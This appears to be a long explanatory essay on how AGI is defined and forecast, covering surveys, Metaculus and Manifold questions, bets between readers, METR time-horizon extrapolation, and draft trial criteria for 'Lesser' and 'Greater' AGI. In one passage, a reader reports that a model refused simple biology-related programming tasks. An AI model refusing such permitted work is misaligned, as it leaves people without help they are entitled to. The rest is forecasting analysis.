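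The critic also found that the institute had misreported the answers. It had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. If every panellist expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, 28% the slow one and 49% the moderate one, they might all be almost certain that the moderate scenario would be the most common choice. A scenario can also be the best match without being a close one. One of the panel's forecasters admitted that he had misunderstood the question in the same way.

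The institute accepted this criticism and changed both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. Both now follow the question's wording and give the result as the share of panellists who will say that the rapid scenario comes closest. The correction concerns how to report the answers, so it doesn't settle how much automation the slow scenario describes.

The institute had found a far larger effect of wording in an earlier study, which the preprint by Grace and colleagues describes. College graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, and their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Their answers were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Wording probably affects AI researchers less, because they are more used to probabilities and have thought more about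 AI.

A later survey, which the institute ran with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, used scenarios that differ more clearly in how independently AI works. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the survey questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. In the moderate scenario, AI completes complex projects "with oversight" and operates semi-autonomous research laboratories. In the rapid scenario, it has as much agency as a chief executive. The moderate scenario resembles a strong Lesser AGI and the rapid one resembles Greater AGI, although both also include achievements, such as writing excellent novels, that have little to do with supervision.

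On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance by 2030 and the rapid scenario 14%. About 62% of American adults are now working or looking for work, and the economists expected that share to be 59.3% in 2030 in the rapid scenario. They therefore thought that AI could become as independent as a chief executive within a few years and that nearly everyone who now has a job would still be working or looking for work, at least at first.

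## How forecasting questions and timeline models define the thresholds

A survey can leave "every task" vague because nobody will have to decide whether machines can do them all. Forecasting platforms award points or money when an event happens, so someone must specify in advance what counts. These resolution criteria are more exact than most definitions of AGI, but they don't always describe what forecasters have in mind.

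### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where people publish forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its two main questions about AGI each set four tests that a single system must pass. A user, Anthony (2020), posted the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August. The table lists the weak question's tests from an older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the general question's tests from a copy on the site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

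| | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust Winograd Schema Challenge | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
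| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Practical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

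A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the case because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. The SAT is an American college entrance exam.

The questions also use different human baselines. According to the weak question's text, a typical college-educated person could easily pass its tests. The general question requires only that some humans could pass its tests, and few people could do well in every subject of the exam set.

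Both questions mainly measure breadth, because they require one "unified" system to have four very different abilities. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress in the game, which rules out a combination of four specialised programs. The questions test independence less. The system has to keep up a conversation, learn a game or build a model car without help, but none of these tasks resembles weeks of unsupervised work.

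Neither question tests whether a system could replace an employee. A system could pass all eight tests and still cost more than an employee, fail to remember its clients from one day to the next, and need someone to check everything it writes. Even the programming test allows one wrong answer in ten. The weak question therefore sets a lower bar than Lesser AGI, and its four tests are only a small sample of "most kinds of cognitive work". The general question requires a robot, which Greater AGI doesn't, but its other requirements are much easier to meet than doing virtually every desk job.

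Some forecasters share this doubt. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on Manifold, a prediction site that mostly uses play money, raises the worry that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities might satisfy the general question. Traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would hesitate to call the system that satisfied it AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence of wider opinion.

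### How the medians moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one distribution. The median is the date by which the community gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

| Date of the figures | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Latest, 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

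During 2025, both Metaculus medians moved later even though AI models were improving. The general question's median moved from April 2030 in February to June 2033 in October. The weak question's median, which was 2 May 2027 in July, moved to a date five months later. In 2026, the general question's median moved earlier by more than two and a half years.

The gap between the medians has narrowed from about five years and eight months in October 2025 to a little over three years. Forecasters don't have to give reasons, so the cause is uncertain. They may have become more optimistic about robots, which only the general question requires. The ranges remain wide. In Metaculus's latest figures, the middle half of the distribution runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weak question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one.

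The forecast for the weak question has a longer record of changes. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a forecast of 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and then January 2026 about a year later. When someone opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. The Metaculus question was still open after both October 2025 and January 2026 had passed. Forecasters who expected AI to improve quickly were right about that, but they also had to predict when someone would show that a system met the criteria.

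### Why the weak question can stay open

The question about a school exam and an Atari game remains unresolved, even though an AI system can solve research-level mathematics. The question also requires passing a test "of the type" that would win the silver prize in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019. Anyone could organise an equivalent test, so the end of the contest removed a regular occasion for it without making the criterion impossible to meet.

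Another problem with the test is that companies train their assistants to admit that they are machines. A commenter on Manifold pointed out that an honest AI would fail any Turing test in which a judge asked whether it was human. The market's creator replied that the human participants could also pretend to be AI, which would make the question useless to the judges. The commenter thought nobody would ever run such an elaborate test.

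An outdated rule about training data may also have delayed the question's resolution. The older version required a system to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Models are trained on much of the internet, where practice exams are common, so a strong model could fail this condition. The 2026 wording no longer contains the limit.

The remaining requirement is *Montezuma's Revenge*, which a system must learn from the screen and the standard controls within the limit on playing time. One trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of this game and the requirement for a unified system. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current model might learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, but ARC-AGI-3 uses different games, so a good score there doesn't prove that it would.

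Every criterion looks achievable eventually, so all that is missing is probably a demonstration that one system can pass all four tests. Companies have little reason to provide one, because they gain little by publicising a system's skill at a 1980s game. Metaculus would also accept a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. Greg Brockman's remark about AGI after Astra's release doesn't qualify, because he didn't mention these tests. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

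The question could resolve late because nobody runs its four tests, but it could also resolve too early because someone trains a model specifically to pass them. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which someone gives GPT-5 extra training on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting single network could explain its answers, so it might count as unified, but the extra training would not make it more general and might make it worse at other tasks.

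### A list of feats

Marcus and Brundage's bet, which runs to the end of 2027, uses ten tasks that are much harder to train for, by accident or by design. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who isn't a programmer. Others require producing a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery with little or no human involvement.

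For Brundage to win, AI must succeed at eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require prize-winning work, so AI must manage at least one of those three even if it does all the others. The bet measures breadth and some independence, and a few of its tasks set a standard far above that of an ordinary professional. An AI that ran every accounts department in the country unaided could still lose the bet because its screenplays weren't good enough. Winning also wouldn't show that an AI could keep track of a client for six months.

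Applying the list takes judgement, even though it looks precise. Someone must decide whether a screenplay that won nothing was good enough to win an Oscar. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* depends only on the ten-domain score that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, but we couldn't tell from a score of 96 whether a business could do without its staff.

### A market about remote workers

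Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, tried to avoid such technicalities by asking about replacement directly. His Manifold market concerns the year in which AI reaches human-level intelligence "mentally, not physically", and uses the drop-in remote worker as its standard. Reeves also requires a long Turing test with expert judges, but passing isn't enough, because a system might be convincing for two hours and incoherent by the next day. He doesn't count it against the AI if the judges recognise it only because it is too fast or too clever.

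He also sets a condition on cost. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human at market rates doesn't qualify. One that is slower but much cheaper might, as might one that is more expensive but much faster. Reeves's test is whether it "commonly" makes sense to use the AI instead of hiring a person. This is close to Greater AGI, but "commonly" could mean a third of remote jobs, while Greater AGI requires virtually all of them.

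As of September 2025, Reeves had not settled on a threshold and was warning people not to trade until he had answered more of their questions. One trader offered criteria drafted by Claude 3.7. These would require the AI to complete at least 90% of its assignments in at least three common fields of office work, with no more supervision than an average worker in the same role. It would also have to take part in meetings and learn a company's procedures from limited documents.

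Someone replied with a simpler test, whether employers hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI to people. They noted that this might first become true of the cheapest and least skilled workers, and suggested a typical college-educated native speaker in a rich country as the standard. Preference is a good test because employers already weigh quality, cost and trouble when they hire. However, it measures their habits as well as the AI's ability, since an employer who had never tried the AI might keep preferring people for years.

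A faithful definition depends on the person who applies it. Reeves was betting in his own market, though he promised to explain his reasoning, listen to objections and hand over the final decision if necessary. RemNi created *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one of a series of markets on the arrival of AGI, but later deleted the account, which left Manifold's moderators to settle the criteria. One moderator expected the remote-worker standard to be harder to meet than an extreme Turing test. Because he was betting heavily against early AGI, he leaned towards the Turing test to avoid being accused of favouring his own side.

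In November 2025 a moderator made Reeves's market the baseline for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*. If Reeves rules that AGI has not arrived in any year up to the deadline, this market also resolves to no. If he rules that it has, the moderators will look more closely before resolving the market. Several apparently separate forecasts may therefore depend on Reeves's judgement, and their agreement isn't independent evidence.

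### What counts as replacing a worker

Private bets run into the same difficulty sooner, because both sides must agree before any money changes hands. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A reader replied that employment in such jobs should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered Alexander a three-to-one bet in which he would either win $3,000 or lose $1,000. Those odds are fair for an event with a 25% chance.

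Those odds were fair, but for a different event. Other readers pointed out that Alexander had predicted what AI could do, and had allowed separately for the time before companies used it. One reader took his 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and his 25% chance that adoption takes less than three years, multiplied them, and got a one in sixteen chance of AI doing half of all knowledge work by 2030. That calculation assumes the two are independent. It also leaves out other ways to reach the same result, such as AGI in 2028 followed by two years of very fast adoption, so the probability that Alexander's figures imply is higher.

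The readers then looked for something they could measure. One proposed betting on whether unemployment among college graduates, then about 3%, would exceed 20% at the end of 2027. Another objected that graduates who lost desk jobs might find work elsewhere. A third offered $1,000 against $1 that AI would not replace 90% of knowledge workers by 2027, but first wanted to know how to define "knowledge work" and "replace", and whether to count individual jobs or types of job.

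Each possible meaning would settle the bet differently. Suppose AI takes over all the routine work at an accounting firm with 100 employees, and the firm stops hiring juniors but dismisses nobody. If we count dismissals, AI has replaced no one. If we count unfilled vacancies, it may have replaced 15 people in three years. If we count the people the firm could dismiss tomorrow without losing output, and there are 60 of them, AI can already replace 60. This last number is the one that matters for Greater AGI, but unlike the other two, it doesn't appear in the payroll.

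Employment figures could mislead in the other direction too. One reader asked how to distinguish AI's effects from an ordinary recession, and suggested looking for unemployment and productivity rising together. Another argued that if AI did 90% of the work and total output grew tenfold, the remaining 10% could keep everyone busy, which would be Lesser AGI without job losses.

Returning to a definition based on capability didn't settle the argument either. One reader thought that Claude Fable already met Alexander's standard. Another replied that it refused even simple programming tasks related to biology and still got stuck in loops when it wrote code. They disagreed even though they had the same definition and were discussing a model already on sale. "Do 90% of jobs" doesn't specify how good the work must be or how much help the AI may have, so each reader filled in those conditions from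 experience.

### A sequence that starts with an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones instead of relying on a single term. The first is an automated coder, which could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The second is AI that can do all of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. The third is AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is superintelligence.

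The automated coder is a replacement milestone for one occupation. It requires more independence than Lesser AGI but far less breadth than either Lesser or Greater AGI. Greater AGI comes somewhere before the expert-matching milestone because it requires only the skill of typical workers. The order affects the forecast because each milestone can speed up AI research and so bring the next one closer.

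METR's time horizons provide the starting point. A forecaster estimates how long a horizon an automated coder would need and how quickly horizons double. If *H*<sub>now</sub> is the present horizon, *H*<sub>needed</sub> the required one and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*<sub>needed</sub> / *H*<sub>now</sub>).

Suppose the present horizon is 16 hours and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The horizon must then grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, so seven doublings would take 28 to 31 months. Requiring a horizon of ten working years instead would add 13 to 15 months.

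If the trend holds, a tenfold disagreement about the required time horizon moves the date by little more than a year. The choice of success rate could move it as much, and this calculation leaves out any skill that METR's tasks don't test.

The trend may not hold, because AI that writes code well could shorten the doubling time and chip shortages could lengthen it. Alexander calls the speed of such self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his forecast. He thinks the AI Futures Project has done some of the best work on this question, but notes that its members have low confidence in the answer. He also expects the world's supply of computing power to become a constraint around 2028.

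Two of those members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, use the same definitions, but Kokotajlo expects the milestones earlier. Alexander mostly defers to the project's current timelines, which are longer than those in *AI 2027*. He prefers Lifland's dates because Kokotajlo's seem to him to need a complicated argument that limited computing power won't slow the discovery of better algorithms. Alexander's median of 2034 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs thus reflects something like Lifland's view. In his most likely scenario, such AI arrives in 2031, but his median is later because he gives considerable probability to much later dates.

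### How much disagreement comes from definitions

In their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause only part of the disagreement about dates. They distinguish three targets that forecasters often confuse: what AI can technically do, how far organisations have adopted it, and how much society has changed as a result. Alexander's readers confused the first two when they tried to turn a forecast about ability into a bet about employment.

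Forecasters still disagree substantially after they have agreed on a definition and seen the same information. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Kokotajlo and Lifland are one example. Even a single forecaster using one definition can be very uncertain, as Alexander's 25% and 75% dates are 18 years apart.

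Different definitions probably account for most of the 69 years between the two milestones in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the respondents came from the same population. They can't explain why the forecast for Metaculus's general question moved by three years in eight months, since its criteria hardly changed. Sarma and colleagues report that over a longer period, Metaculus's forecasts for its AGI thresholds, including the version with a robot, have gone from about 50 years away to about five.

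The same review warns that forecasters have almost no resolved questions about AGI against which to check their accuracy. Someone who has forecast elections well may not be good at forecasting AGI. The review advises preparing for several possible futures and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a change of plan. Its examples of triggers include AI completing software projects that last several weeks by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are narrower than the Lesser AGI and Greater AGI thresholds, and an outsider could come closer to checking them.

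### Two draft questions

To forecast separate dates for Lesser and Greater AGI, a platform would have to turn each working definition into criteria. The pair below shows one way. The numbers are illustrative, and an "hour of work" means the amount of work the human in the comparison does in an hour.

| | Lesser AGI | Greater AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | One system must pass in 24 of 40 desk occupations, which the organisers draw by lot from the official list when the trial starts | The same system must pass in 38 of the 40 |
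| Work | Tasks that a manager assigns | The whole job, including noticing what needs doing |
| Human comparison group | Typical workers with at least two years in the occupation | The people who now hold the jobs, with the best AI tools on sale |
| Permitted supervision | 15 minutes per hour of work | 2 minutes per hour of work |
| Cost ceiling, including supervision | Twice the cost of employing the human | The cost of employing the human |
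| Trial length | 4 weeks | 6 months |
| Judge | Three practitioners per occupation, who don't know which work is the AI's | Auditors measure output before and after the staff leave, and an independent panel settles disputes |

The organisers draw the occupations only when the trial starts, so that nobody can train a system specifically for them and the work is current. Two minutes of supervision per hour comes to 16 minutes in an eight-hour day, about what a competent employee might need. The cost ceiling for Lesser AGI is high because the definition doesn't require AI to be cheap, but it still excludes systems that need enormous computing power for simple tasks such as writing a letter.

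For each hour of work, a hypothetical system called Juniper uses $9 of computing power and ten minutes of a $60-an-hour supervisor's time. It therefore costs $19 an hour, compared with $50 for a typical worker. After four weeks, the practitioners find its work at least as good as the typical worker's in 31 of the 40 occupations. Juniper stays within every limit, so the Lesser AGI question resolves yes.

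In the longer trial, supervisors may spend only two minutes per hour on Juniper. It costs less than before, at $11 an hour, but mistakes that supervisors used to catch now reach customers. It also forgets arrangements that clients made in the second month, a failure that a four-week trial could not reveal. Its output meets the standard in just 19 occupations, so Juniper fails the Greater AGI question by a wide margin. The two trials together would show a forecaster that Juniper falls short on reliability and memory, and that cost is no longer an obstacle.

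Small changes to the thresholds could have reversed the Lesser AGI result. Juniper would have failed if the organisers had allowed only five minutes of supervision or required 32 occupations instead of 24. The Greater AGI result is less sensitive, because 19 is far below 38, but a better system could pass or fail by luck. A system able to do 95% of all desk occupations would pass in at least 38 of 40 randomly chosen ones about 68% of the time, and one able to do only 90% would still do so about 22% of the time. Testing 400 occupations would reduce the role of chance but cost roughly ten times as much.

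Even these trials need judges to decide when work is good enough and whether the AI or a bad season caused a fall in output. Precise criteria, such as a score on a set of exam questions, are easy to check and hard to dispute, but a system can meet them without being able to do the work that people care about. Criteria like Reeves's describe the intended event but leave forecasters guessing how a particular person will rule.

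A platform could ask for two forecasts. Forecasters would first give the date when they expect a system to meet the precise criteria, and then the chance that an independent panel, after watching that system work for six months, would agree that it had crossed the threshold. If the date was 2028 but the chance was only 20%, readers would know that forecasters expected AI to pass the tests well before it could do the jobs.
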